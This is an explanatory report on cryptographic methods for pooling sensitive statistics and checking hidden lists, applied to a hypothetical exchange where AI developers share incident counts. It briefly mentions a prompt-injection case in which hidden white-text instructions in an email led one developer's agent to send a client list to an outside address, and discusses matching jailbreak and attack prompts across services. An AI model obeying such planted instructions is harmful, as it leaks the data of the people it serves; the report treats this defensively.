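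A phone reported figures such as the number of alerts it had shown and the risk scores it had calculated. It gave ranges instead of exact values, as a row of 0s and 1s with a 1 for the range that applied. (It also flipped an occasional digit at random, for extra protection.) In the United States the report then took this route:

1. The phone split each digit into two shares. It encrypted one set of shares for the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, and the other for the National Cancer Institute, a federal research agency.
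2. It sent both sets to Apple or Google, depending on the type of phone. The company checked that they came from a genuine device, removed the internet address and exact upload time, and passed each set on. It could not read either.
3. ISRG and the cancer institute decrypted their own shares, checked that the hidden values were allowed, and added the shares up.
4. MITRE combined the two subtotals and showed the result to the health authority.

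MITRE's analysts can open the airline data in ASIAS, but here they received only subtotals covering many phones.

Geoghegan, an engineer at ISRG, says in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (2022) that millions of phones ran exposure notifications. He believed the analytics were one of the largest uses of secure multiparty computation up to then. Users had to agree to the analytics separately, and he doesn't say how many phones contributed.

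Washington State's servers recorded about 155,000 positive tests that users reported between March 2021 and February 2022, but not the alerts that followed. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State’s digital COVID-19 exposure notification system* (Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues, 2024) used the split statistics to estimate that phones had shown 1,089,000 alerts. It also estimated that an average of 3.7% of the people alerted in the spring of 2021 went on to report an infection, compared with 2.2% the following winter, when the Omicron variant was spreading.

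From these and other figures, Elder and colleagues estimated that the system had prevented 64,000 cases, with a range of 35,000 to 92,000 depending on how many people stayed at home after an alert. The figure for how many stayed at home came from an ordinary survey, so the largest uncertainty had little to do with splitting the data.

The privacy measures limited what the state could learn. The random flips made counts below about 100 unreliable. The phones sent no ages or ethnicities, so the state couldn't see whether the system worked worse for some groups. It also couldn't follow one person through several alerts. Elder and colleagues still think that strong privacy probably helped persuade so many people to turn the system on. Developers nervous about showing their incident counts might respond in the same way.

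### Proving that a hidden number is allowed

If nobody can see the contributions, a contributor could send nonsense. Suppose D reports 94 instead of 1. Modulo 101, adding 94 is the same as subtracting 7, so the servers would get an ordinary-looking total of 7 instead of 15.

Prio therefore makes each contributor attach a proof that its hidden number is within an allowed range. In Apple and Google's version, the phone proves that every hidden digit x is 0 or 1, the only values for which x(x − 1) = 0. The developers could use the same proof by writing their counts in binary, so that C's 7 becomes 0111, and sharing each digit separately. Four binary digits can't represent anything above 15, which rules out 94.

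Each server can add hidden numbers by adding its own shares, but multiplying hidden numbers is harder because the answer depends on shares that the other server holds. The contributor does the multiplication instead, and the servers check it. For one digit, a simplified version goes like this:

1. The contributor draws a straight line f(t) that has a random height at t = 0 and the height x at t = 1. It draws a second line g(t) that has another random height at t = 0 and the height x − 1 at t = 1.
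2. It multiplies the lines to get a curve, h(t) = f(t) × g(t). If x is 0 or 1, the curve's height at t = 1 is 0.
3. It sends the servers shares of x, of the two random heights, and of the curve's heights at t = 0 and t = 2. The servers fill in the height at t = 1 themselves, as 0. Three points are enough to fix the curve.
4. The servers use a random point r, which can be anything except 1. Each works out its own shares of f(r), g(r) and h(r), and they exchange these. They accept the digit if f(r) × g(r) = h(r).

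If x is 1 and the random heights are 20 and 5, then f(t) = 20 − 19t and g(t) = 5 − 5t. Modulo 101, the lines have heights 64 and 91 at r = 3, and their product is 67. The curve's height at r = 3 is also 67, so the servers accept.

If a cheat sets x to 50, the product at t = 1 should be 50 × 49, which is 26 modulo 101, but the servers have filled in 0. Their curve therefore differs from the true product, and two different curves of this type meet at two points at most. There are 100 possible values of r, so the cheat has at most a 2% chance of going undetected. With the much larger modulus of a real system, the chance is negligible. The servers don't learn x from the exchange, because the random heights disguise f(r) and g(r).

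A cheating phone must not know r in advance, or it could build a false curve that passes the test at r. In the American system, Apple's or Google's server picked r after the phone had sent its report.

The proof doesn't show whether an allowed number is true. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey of people's heights that accepts values from 80 to 250 cm. Nobody can claim to be 400 cm tall, but anyone can distort the average by sending in several false heights within the range. Similarly, B could have five incidents but report 0 with a valid proof.

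A false submission matters more from an AI developer than from a phone, because one dishonest phone among a million hardly changes a total. If B hid five incidents, the exchange would publish 15 when the truth was 20, and it would have no record to inspect if someone became suspicious. An outside auditor could compare B's logs with the number it submitted, but only if B had kept both the logs and a record of its submission.

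### What the two servers have to get right

The collusion threshold is two. If both operators combine their shares, they can read every contribution, and so can an intruder who breaks into both servers. One operator alone can leak only random numbers.

To avoid shared weaknesses, the organisers of the pandemic system put one server on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's, so that neither cloud company could reassemble the data. This made the system harder to build. Geoghegan explains that a program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times before it could open a file on Google's. A mistake in setting up any part of this arrangement could leave a security hole.

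The operators were less independent in law, because American courts had power over both the cancer institute, which belongs to the US government, and ISRG, a Californian non-profit. ISRG's *Legal Transparency Report* (2026) records that it complied with 16 criminal subpoenas and two court orders in the second half of 2025, all of them about Let's Encrypt. An AI exchange could choose operators in different countries. It could also have each operator delete its shares after adding them up, although a court could order the operators to stop deleting, as one did with OpenAI.

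Phone users also had to trust Apple to do more than pass on reports. Phones accepted the two operators' encryption keys because a certificate authority that Apple controlled had vouched for them. Apple could in principle have vouched for its own keys instead and read both halves of what iPhones sent. It also writes the iPhone's software, so it could have read the figures before the phone split them. AI developers could avoid this particular dependence by checking the keys and the splitting software themselves.

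One honest operator is enough for secrecy, but both must be honest for the total to be correct. If the first server announced 72 instead of 70, the exchange would publish 17, and no developer could tell it was wrong. MITRE compared the two servers' lists of accepted reports and discarded a batch if the lists differed. That would catch a server that had lost reports, but not one that announced a false sum.

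Both operators are also necessary to keep the service running. Additive sharing needs every piece, so if ISRG had shut down before releasing its subtotals, the cancer institute's shares would have been worthless. (Threshold encryption, which splits a decryption key instead of the data, can allow for a missing party.)

Ordinary faults are also hard to find. Geoghegan points out that a corrupted share looks like a good one, since both are meant to look random. A full test of the pandemic system needed two phones and the servers of at least three organisations, which had no common release schedule or even a common calendar. The engineers also had to make versions of the phone software without the random flips to know what the right answer was.

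### Who may ask, and about how many

In the pandemic system, the results went only to the health authority, which could choose to share them. Data came only from places whose health authority had signed up. Neither ISRG nor the cancer institute could work out the totals alone.

The Distributed Aggregation Protocol, a proposed internet standard based on the same arrangement, sets out more general rules. A coordinator, called the collector, requests results from two operators. The parties agree on a minimum batch size, and the operators must refuse to release a total that covers fewer reports. The draft lets each project choose the minimum, because it depends on how sensitive the data are and whether the project adds noise.

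The protocol also counts each report only once and releases each batch only once. This would prevent the subtraction that revealed C's 7 from two published totals, because the operators would refuse to use the reports from the first total again for the second. The developers could still reveal C's figure by agreeing to resubmit their counts for another question, so someone has to compare new questions with old ones.

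A minimum batch size is easy to defeat if anyone can submit reports. Suppose the minimum is five, and a dishonest coordinator invents four developers that each report 0 and batches their reports with C's. The total is 7, so the coordinator learns that C reported 7. One of the operators could also try to assemble a batch entirely from one contributor's reports. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that where contributors can prove their identity, each operator should check that a batch includes reports from enough different contributors.

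Five known companies can identify themselves more easily than millions of anonymous phones can. They should set the minimum batch size in developers, not incidents, because seven of the 15 incidents are C's, so a batch of seven could all come from C. But with only five developers, there is little choice of minimum. If it is five and E misses the deadline, nobody gets a total that quarter. If it is four, the exchange can publish without E, but each developer's figure is then combined with fewer others and is less well hidden.

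### After the pandemic

According to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*, Apple and Google shut down exposure notifications on 18 September 2023. That left the analytics with nothing to measure. By then ISRG had turned its part of the work into a general service called Divvi Up. An app sends one share to Divvi Up and the other to a server run by someone else. In October 2023, Divvi Up named its first production user, Horizontal, a non-profit that works with human rights defenders. It also announced that month that the web browser Firefox would use the service for some of its telemetry.

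The service was still running at the end of 2025. ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer praising it and describes a new type of calculation the two organisations designed together. ISRG doesn't say how many customers it has or how much data they send, so it is hard to judge how widely companies have adopted the method.

The standard has taken longer than planned. According to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*, engineers from Divvi Up, Cloudflare and Mozilla started work on it in February 2021, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, adopted it the following year. The group aimed to send it to the IETF's leadership for approval by December 2023. When the group published draft 20 in October 2026, it had reached consensus, but the protocol still needed a formal write-up. An AI exchange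 could build on the draft now, as Divvi Up has done, but might have to change its software when the final version appears.

### Counts and unfamiliar traces

Splitting the data could also hide the size of C's business from the coordinator. Each developer could split its number of agent sessions the same way it splits its number of incidents. The exchange would then learn the combined incident rate for all five developers without learning how many sessions C had or that it had 7 incidents.

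The two-server design would also work for the comparison of two blood thinners. Each site can calculate its expected number of bleeds, then split both that number and its actual number between the servers. The servers would produce only the two totals, which are enough to calculate the ratio.

In each case, somebody has to decide what to count before the contributors split anything. Geoghegan says that Prio works well for numbers with clear limits but less well for text that can be any length, such as a web address. He points to a later system, Poplar, that lets two servers find text that many contributors have in common without learning the rest. Poplar might pick out the white text that reached A, D and E if all the copies were identical, but it would be much less useful if the attacker had reworded each email.

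Neither system would have helped anyone understand the first attack. Before the accounting firm complained, no developer had a reason to count emails with instructions in white text. Developer A might have submitted the event under "data sent to the wrong address", and the servers would have added 1 to that category. No analyst could later have found the email there, because the servers never received it. An engineer at A has to read the trace and work out what happened. The exchange can then ask all five developers how many such emails their agents have received, provided they have kept the relevant logs.

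## Cyber-loss statistics computed on encrypted company data

Companies rarely tell one another how much a cyberattack cost them or which of their defences failed. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) presents a system, Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement, that let researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compute joint statistics on both for seven large firms. The firms did not have to show their figures to the researchers or to one another. The system is a closer precedent for AI incidents than the pandemic phone statistics, because the contributors were a small group of companies with failures they preferred to keep private.

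### What the seven companies contributed and learned

The companies averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in yearly revenue, according to Finadium's reprint of MIT's announcement, and their data covered 50 security incidents. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* lists what each company reported: the defences it had in place, every monetary loss from an attack over two years, and the defensive failures behind each loss.

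Much of the work came before any encryption. The researchers chose large firms that had a chief information security officer and could spare staff. These staff helped design the questions and then collected the answers inside their own companies. AI developers would have to do the same, and would probably find it harder because they have no settled list of safeguards.

The results pointed to four expensive kinds of failure:

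- Failing to stop malware, especially ransomware, by relying mostly on anti-malware software, backups and reminders to staff about suspicious emails.
- Letting attackers communicate through unauthorised ports, the numbered channels through which computers accept network connections.
- Keeping a poor inventory of hardware.
- Managing logs badly, and not using automated analysis to spot incidents in them.

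Three kinds of failure each caused losses of more than $1 million, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*.

The finding about ports is the most interesting, because all seven companies said they blocked unauthorised ones. A survey of defences alone would have suggested no problem. By also asking about losses, the researchers could see that the blocking had gaps or that somebody was neglecting it. They couldn't tell which from the totals, though an analyst with the incident records might have been able to.

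Seven companies and 50 incidents are too few for firm conclusions about cyber risk, and the researchers called the results a proof of concept. They hoped for 70 or 80 companies, which MIT News says would let them put a dollar figure on the risk of a particular defence failing. Many of the firms they approached wanted to see the first results before contributing.

The team later used SCRAM to survey American local governments. Weitzner's (2024) slides, *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*, report data from 84 organisations. Backups had an adoption score of 96 out of 100, while a practice labelled "check work" scored 23 and was in the category with the highest losses. In the slides' example, a town with average security has a 1.6% chance of an incident in a year and an average loss of $157,688 if one happens, which gives an expected loss of about $2,523 a year. The researchers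 had hoped to produce this kind of figure for companies.

### Adding up numbers that nobody can read

SCRAM combines secure multiparty computation with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate an encrypted answer from encrypted values. The companies encrypted their data, a central server did the calculation, and every company then had to help decrypt the result.

A toy scheme shows how this can work. It is simpler than SCRAM's because it supports only addition, and its numbers are far too small to be secure. All arithmetic is modulo 47.

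1. Each developer picks a secret key s and publishes 2 to the power s. C picks 2 and publishes 4. Multiplying the five published numbers gives 32, the joint public key.
2. To encrypt its count m, a developer picks a random number r and sends the server two numbers, 2^r and 2^m × 32^r. C has 7 incidents and picks r = 3, so it sends 8 and 24.
3. The server multiplies all the first numbers together and gets 36. It multiplies all the second numbers together and gets 21. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so the 21 now contains 2^15, disguised by another factor.
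4. Each developer raises 36 to the power of its secret key and publishes the result. These five pieces multiply to 18, which is the disguising factor.
5. Anyone can now remove it. The number that gives 21 when multiplied by 18 is 9, and 2^15 also leaves 9, so the total is 15.

| Developer | Count | Secret key | Random number | Encrypted count | Piece for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 6 | 17, 37 | 24 |
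| B | 0 | 9 | 10 | 37, 16 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 3 | 8, 24 | 27 |
| D | 1 | 6 | 7 | 34, 14 | 37 |
| E | 4 | 7 | 14 | 28, 32 | 16 |
| Combined | 15 | | | 36, 21 | 18 |

When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no known method would let an ordinary computer work out C's secret key from the number C published. This is weaker secrecy than additive secret sharing offers, because the encrypted count contains C's 7 and only the difficulty of the calculation protects it.

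The SCRAM team says that participants protect themselves "by agreeing to unlock only the result", which works only if they can recognise the result. If the server gave the developers C's 8 and 24 as the combined values, their five pieces would reveal C's count of 7. Each developer should therefore get a copy of all five encrypted counts and do the multiplication itself before it publishes its piece.

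An exchange that needed to compute more than sums could build on existing software. *PANTHERIA* (Polyakov, Peikert and Liu, 2026) describes shared-key versions of several more powerful encryption schemes that two software libraries, OpenFHE and Lattigo, include.

### All the keys, or only some

SCRAM needs every participant's key to unlock data. A designer could instead hand out keys so that any t of the n holders can unlock it. For t = 2, the joint secret can be the height of a straight line at zero, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is compatible with every possible secret. For t = 3, the designer uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Each holder can apply its own point to the encrypted total and publish only the resulting piece, so the holders never need to pool their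 points.

If the five developers hold the keys, the choice of t has these effects:

| Keys needed | Who could decrypt C's count without C's help | Key holders who can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Nobody | None |
| 4 of 5 | A, B, D and E together | One |
| 3 of 5 | Any three of the others | Two |

Under the rule of five, C's data stay encrypted even if thieves steal the other four keys, so C doesn't have to trust anyone else's key management. But if E loses its key, or drops out after the companies have submitted their counts, nobody can read the total, and the other four have to make new keys and start again.

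E could also wait until the other four have published their pieces, work out the total of 15 alone, and then refuse to publish its own piece, leaving the others unable to do the same. With a threshold of three, E couldn't block them, because they wouldn't need its piece.

Requiring all five keys seems reasonable for a quarterly total, since a failed computation can usually just be repeated. It would be too risky for an encrypted archive meant to last ten years, because companies merge, close and lose keys. Requiring any three of the five would suit the archive better, especially if the exchange gave some of the keys to universities or auditors, which have less to gain from C's secrets than its competitors do.

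### What Boston's employers needed

*Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, describes how they ran Boston's wage study. Unlike AI developers, most of the employers in the study couldn't be expected to hire cryptographers, and their experience shows what else a contributor needs.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure the pay gap from employers' own records. It spent more than a year looking for a way to keep each employer's data confidential, and at first no outside body would risk receiving the raw salaries. Boston University then offered a method based on additive secret sharing, in which the university and the council could each read only one share of every figure. Lapets and colleagues argue that the two had no incentive to collude because both wanted the study to succeed.

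The number of participating employers grew from 69 in 2016 to 114 in 2017, according to slides from a USENIX conference. The 2017 data covered 166,705 employees, about 16% of the Greater Boston workforce. For every dollar white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Black women 52 cents and Hispanic women 49 cents.

The 100% Talent Compact required employers that joined to help analyse wage gaps by reporting salary data anonymously. Massachusetts has since passed a law on wage reporting, and Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* reports that companies can use the university's platform to comply with it. An AI exchange would likewise need a contract specifying who must answer, which question, and who gets the result, because encryption doesn't settle these matters.

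The software had to suit human resources staff. They filled in something like a spreadsheet in an ordinary browser, using categories similar to those on a standard federal employment form. They could submit their figures once and go offline, whereas a SCRAM participant has to help decrypt the result. Lapets and colleagues also found it important that the method was simple enough to explain to people with no technical training.

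Errors caused more difficulty because nobody could look through the submissions and notice that an employer had typed an extra zero. Contributors who found their own mistakes could send a corrected version, but other errors went into the total and were often impossible to remove.

The same software failed in a smaller project in March 2018, when nine companies reported their dealings with local minority-owned businesses. The organisers had held many training sessions and collected the data within a week. But the software could not accept figures above about 4.3 billion, and one company's was higher. The university raised the limit to about 1.1 trillion during the collection, using a more general system to rebuild the hidden shares without reading them. The repair revealed that one company's figure was above the old limit, but Lapets and colleagues say anyone could have inferred this from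 the company's public earnings reports.

A browser can prevent some mistakes before it encrypts anything. If C enters 70 after reporting 7 in the previous quarter, the browser can display a prompt to confirm the figure. This check runs on C's own computer, so it reveals nothing to anyone else.

### What the answer gives away

Even when the counts are encrypted, developers can still subtract what they know from the published total of 15. The table shows how quickly the possibilities shrink as they combine their counts.

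| Who combines their counts | What they know about the rest | Sets of counts that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (an outsider's view) | Five developers had 15 | 3,876 |
| C alone | A, B, D and E had 8 | 165 |
| C and D | A, B and E had 7 | 36 |
| A, C and D | B and E had 4 | 5 |
| A, B, C and D | E had 4 | 1 |

The cryptography is intact in every row, and nobody has stolen a key or decrypted an individual count. Even requiring all five keys to unlock the total makes no difference, because E itself helped to unlock it. Sometimes one developer can work out the others' counts without any partners. If a quarter's total were 7, the same as C's own count, C would know that nobody else had reported an incident.

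Each extra statistic narrows the possibilities. Suppose the exchange also announces that exactly one developer had no incidents and that three had at least three each. C belongs to the group of three, so the other four must consist of one with none, one with 1 or 2, and two with at least 3. Those four had 8 incidents altogether, so their counts must be either 0, 1, 3 and 4 or 0, 2, 3 and 3. C still has to match the counts to names, but a news story about an incident at D might be enough to start.

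*Advancing SCRAM*, an MIT thesis by Magrefty (2024), shows that SCRAM's published results reveal sensitive information about individual participants. Magrefty used linear programming, a method for finding values that fit a set of totals and limits. In *Beyond Cryptography*, another MIT thesis, Pence (2022) looked for an alternative to differential privacy because SCRAM had few contributors and its users could accept little noise. If only five developers answer a yes-or-no question, randomly changing one answer moves the result by 20 percentage points.

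One of Magrefty's remedies is to group similar values and publish a summary of each group. In the simplest version, the exchange might report that two developers averaged 0.5 incidents and three averaged about 4.7. But C would know that it was in the higher group and could work out that the other two members had 7 incidents between them. The method hides more when the groups are larger.

A minimum group size has the same problem. With only five developers, an exchange that refuses to publish any figure covering fewer than five companies can't release any breakdown by type of product, including the total for the four that sell office agents. C can still subtract its 7 from the overall total.

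A rule that counts every company that answered can still expose one company's loss. Suppose the exchange asks how much money each developer lost because of bad logging, and only C and E lost anything. All five answered, so the total passes the test. If E suspects that the other three lost nothing, it can subtract its own loss from the total to get C's. The program could count the non-zero answers in encrypted form and withhold the total if there are too few, but everyone would then learn from the refusal that few developers had the problem.

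A larger group would help more, and the later SCRAM survey, with 84 organisations, shows that large groups are possible where there are enough similar bodies. Frontier AI has too few. Only six companies took part in the Frontier Model Forum's pilot, so if the exchange required at least 20 contributors, it could publish nothing about them as a group. It could add companies that only use agents, but if nearly all of those reported no incidents, the total would still come almost entirely from the developers.

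The exchange could also publish less precise answers. If it reported only that there had been between 10 and 20 incidents, A, B, C and D could work out only that E had between 0 and 9. The answers would be less useful to the developers, since a rise from 11 incidents to 19 would not change the published range.

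## Checking records against a hidden list

Suppose developer D has found white text in a customer's email and wants to know whether anyone has reported it before. D only needs a yes or no from a shared list of known attacks, not a total or another company's log. Lists of abusive accounts or hostile internet addresses work the same way. Online platforms already share a list of terrorist content as hashes, the short fingerprints that Certificate Transparency uses. A system for screening DNA orders goes further: it hides the order from the people who run the list, and the list from the people who place the order.

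### The terrorist-content database

Technology companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and it is now an independent non-profit. When a member such as YouTube finds an attacker's video, it computes its hash on its own machines and adds the hash to GIFCT's database with a few labels, without sharing the video. Other members compare the hashes of their users' uploads with the database. A match doesn't remove anything automatically, because each member applies its own rules.

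At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items, nearly all images and videos, according to GIFCT (2025). Members must sign an information-sharing agreement before using it, and GIFCT's *FAQs* say that governments have no access. GIFCT staff manage the database but hold none of the original content, so an intruder would get only hashes and labels.

The drawback is that GIFCT can't see the original content from its hash to check whether it belongs on the list. Members can record whether they agree or disagree with a hash, but only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback. The company that added a hash may also have deleted the original by the time someone questions it.

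### When a hash gives the item away

GIFCT says that nobody can practically turn a hash back into the content. This is reasonable for an exact hash of a video, since nobody could guess every pixel. An IP address is much easier to guess. IPv4, the older and still common type, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses. Anyone with a list of hashed IPv4 addresses could recover all of them in about seven minutes, using a computer that hashes ten million a second.

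C could protect its incident count by hashing it with a long random number, but this doesn't work for a shared list, because A and D must get the same hash from the same address to find a match. They could mix in a secret key that all members share. This would stop outsiders from guessing addresses, but not members or anyone who stole the key from one of them.

GIFCT's database also accepts perceptual hashes, which are similar for images that look alike, so a slightly altered copy can still match. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, cautions in *Perceptual hashing technology* that comparing these hashes measures how similar the images are, not what they show.

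Perceptual hashes can leak more than exact ones. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) tested four types and found that AI models running on consumer hardware could reconstruct images from them. One of the four was PDQ, which GIFCT gives as an example of the perceptual hashes it uses. Reconstruction probably matters little for propaganda that its makers wanted everyone to see, but it would matter a great deal for a victim's intimate photograph. An AI incident record that contains a client's data is more like the photograph, because it is also private.

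### An oblivious lookup in small numbers

A company that makes DNA to order has two secrets to protect when it checks orders for dangerous sequences. An order may reveal a customer's unpublished research, and the list of hazards could help someone cause harm. SecureDNA, a free system that the SecureDNA Foundation launched in late 2022, tries to keep both secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes how it works.

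SecureDNA relies on an oblivious pseudorandom function, a protocol in which one party holds a secret key and another holds an item. The second party gets a scrambled version of its item that depends on the key, and the key holder learns neither the item nor the result. SecureDNA divides the key among several keyservers so that no single server can do the scrambling alone.

The same method would let D check its email. In this toy version the arithmetic is modulo 23, and the exponents are modulo 11 because every number used here gives 1 when raised to the power 11. The full key is 7, split between two keyservers that hold 2 and 5.

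1. D hashes the email and gets 4. It picks a random blinding number, 3, and works out 4³ = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. It sends 18 to both keyservers.
2. The first keyserver raises 18 to the power 2 and returns 2. The second raises 18 to the power 5 and returns 3.
3. D multiplies the replies and gets 6.
4. D removes the blinding by raising 6 to the power 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. It gets 8, the same as 4⁷.
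5. D sends 8 to the database, which holds 8, 13 and 16, and receives the answer yes.

The 8 was already there because whoever compiled the list had put A's copy of the email through the same steps.

| Party | What it saw | What it did not learn |
|---|---|---|
| D | The email, 4, 18, both replies, 6, 8 and the answer | The key, and the other entries |
| First keyserver | 18, its key part 2 and its reply 2 | The email, the other key part and the answer |
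| Second keyserver | 18, its key part 5 and its reply 3 | The email, the other key part and the answer |
| Database | Its list of 8, 13 and 16, D's 8 and the answer | The text of the email |

(With numbers this small D could find the key by trying every possibility, so a real system uses far larger ones, as SCRAM does.)

The keyservers can't learn anything about the email from the 18, because each of the ten possible hashes in this toy version (leaving out 1) turns into 18 with exactly one blinding number from 1 to 10. If D checks the same email tomorrow with the blinding number 5, the keyservers receive 12 and can't tell that it is the same email. But D still ends up with 8, so the database's operator can see that D has asked about the same email twice.

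A thief who copies the database gets 8, 13 and 16 but can't test guesses against them offline, because each guess needs replies from the keyservers, which can reject requests. This is the main advantage over a list of ordinary hashes.

The real system divides the key so that a set number of keyservers is enough to use it, much as three of the five developers could unlock the encrypted archive. The servers can also periodically replace their parts without changing the key. In the toy version, the parts 2 and 5 might become 4 and 3, which still add up to 7. A thief who stole the first server's old 2 and later the second server's new 3 would get a total of 5 instead of 7, so they would not have the key.

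### Who sees what in SecureDNA

The DNA company sees its customer's order because it needs it to make the DNA. The keyservers receive only blinded values. The database receives scrambled pieces of the order and can identify which ones matched. The system counts matches for each company or machine to spot suspicious patterns. The curator, who compiles the list, sees the hazards in plain form.

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, call the SecureDNA Foundation the single root of trust. It issues the certificates that identify everyone else, releases the software and, in their account, generates the key. The 2024 paper had promised a version in which the keyservers would create the key jointly, so that no machine ever held the whole key. Participants would want to know which method their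 system uses, because a complete copy of the key would defeat the purpose of dividing it among servers.

An AI exchange with the same structure would hide D's email from the database's operator but would reveal that D had found a match, and so had probably had an incident. D could avoid this by downloading the scrambled list and looking for 8 on its own computer. That would resemble the most common kind of private set intersection, a family of methods for finding what two lists have in common. In this kind, as ICO's *Private set intersection (PSI)* explains, only the party that asks learns the result. (The ICO is the UK's data protection regulator.)

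SecureDNA's basic security argument assumes that the servers follow the protocol. If the second keyserver returned 4 instead of 3, D would end up with 2, find no match and conclude that its email was new. In a verifiable form of the protocol, a server has to prove that it used the key it committed to. For the database, SecureDNA's designers suggest keeping three copies and taking the majority answer, which would protect against one false reply.

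The privacy measures don't appear to make screening too slow to be practical. SecureDNA's designers ran the customer's side of the program on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, and it handled more than 100 DNA letters a second on each processor core. They also screened 67 million letters of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China, and analysed each gene the system flagged or denied. They remove from the list any fragment that also occurs in harmless DNA, and they say this leaves random matches as the only false alarms. These are the designers' own tests on confidential customer data, so outsiders can't easily repeat them.

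The value of keeping the list secret is less clear. SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that secrecy wasn't very important, except for newly discovered hazards, because public documents already describe most known ones. Sherman and colleagues consider secrecy important and point out that a much simpler system would be enough without it. For AI, its importance would depend on the entry. A jailbreak that has circulated online for a year hardly needs hiding, but the white text does until the developers have found a defence.

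### Members who ask too many questions

A member could try to discover the contents of a hidden list by checking every possible record against it. If the exchange allowed each member 10,000 checks a day, one member would need more than 1,100 years to test all 4.3 billion internet addresses, while testing them against a list of ordinary hashes would take seven minutes.

The limit depends on identity checks, because someone who obtained 100 false memberships could finish in about 12 years. Rate limits also protect the list as a whole much better than they protect an entry that somebody already suspects. A member with a shortlist of 5,000 suspects would need half a day and no false memberships, and C could ask one question to find out whether a particular customer's account was on the list.

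Sherman and colleagues found that SecureDNA's servers didn't properly check the identity of whoever was contacting them, which could have let an attacker get around the limits in some circumstances. They found this flaw without breaking the cryptography, and version 1.1.0 of the software fixed it. They also learned that SecureDNA depends heavily on monitoring for unusual behaviour, which its published design hadn't mentioned. Participants in such a system therefore have to trust the people doing the monitoring as well as the cryptography.

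Raguso et al. (2026) examine how carefully chosen inputs can extract more information from other private matching systems than the designers intended, even where there are safeguards against this. They also note that many of these protocols reveal the size of each party's list. If C submitted one entry for each of its incidents, the other party could learn that C had 7 incidents without reading any of the entries.

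### Who writes the list

In SecureDNA, the curator can read all the hazards, so the design does not keep the full list from every party. The designers suggest that knowledge of a hazard that is not yet public might eventually be limited to two people, the researcher who reports it and a single approved curator.

An AI exchange could work without a curator if each developer put its own attack emails through the keyservers and sent the scrambled values straight to the database. Nobody would then have the whole list in readable form, so nobody could check it. If B added the address of a harmless company by mistake, the other developers might start blocking that company's messages, and the exchange's staff would see only a number. GIFCT's members can ask the contributor about a disputed hash. A hidden list would need a similar procedure, perhaps one in which the two companies involved in a match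 show each other the item.

### Reworded prompts

The oblivious lookup finds only exact matches. In the toy version, items that hash to 2, 3 and 4 become 13, 2 and 8, so two emails that differ by one word look no more alike than two unrelated ones. The method suits account names, web links and the outside address that A's agent sent the client list to. It would miss the white text if the attacker had rephrased it for each victim. Members could add some likely variations to the list, but there are too many ways to write an instruction for this to help much.

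Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, tried a different method at Microsoft, which runs several AI services that are not allowed to share users' prompts with one another. Their program first removes names and other personal details from a suspicious prompt. It then turns the prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Other researchers have reconstructed text from embeddings, so the program keeps only whether each number is positive (1) or negative (0). An embedding that begins 0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6 is reduced to digits that begin 1010. If a reworded version of the prompt begins 0.7, −0.2, −0.1, −0.5, its digits begin 1000, which differs in one place. Finally, the program flips some digits at random, and the service sends the result to the other services to compare with their own prompts.

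In tests of matching attack prompts, BinaryShield scored 0.94, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false matches. SimHash, an older technique for finding similar text, scored 0.77. In a test at the scale of a large company, BinaryShield's accuracy was 79.2%, about 93% of the accuracy the same method achieved without the privacy measures.

These fingerprints bring back the guessing problem. Anyone who suspects that a service received a particular prompt can run that prompt through the same program and check whether the fingerprints are close. The random flips make the comparison less accurate, but enough flips to prevent guessing would also prevent legitimate matching. This risk is easier to accept among Microsoft's services, which all belong to one company, than between A and C.

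### Matching among platforms and AI companies

GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic, a large AI developer, among seven new members, though joining doesn't oblige a company to use the hash database. Lantern, a child-safety programme run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition, is a larger exchange of warnings between platforms. Companies had shared more than 2 million signals through it by the end of 2025, including account details and web links, according to the Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report*. Lantern lets companies act against the same offender on several services, but the Tech Coalition describes it as secure sharing, not as matching in which the companies hide their entries from one another.

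Researchers have proposed oblivious lookups for AI companies too. *VOW* (2026) would let someone check whether a text carries an AI model's watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its word choice, without showing the text to the service that holds the detection key. But as of November 2026, no group of rival AI developers appears to have announced a private matching system for attacks or abusive accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange lists of jailbreaks, so those would be an obvious place to start.

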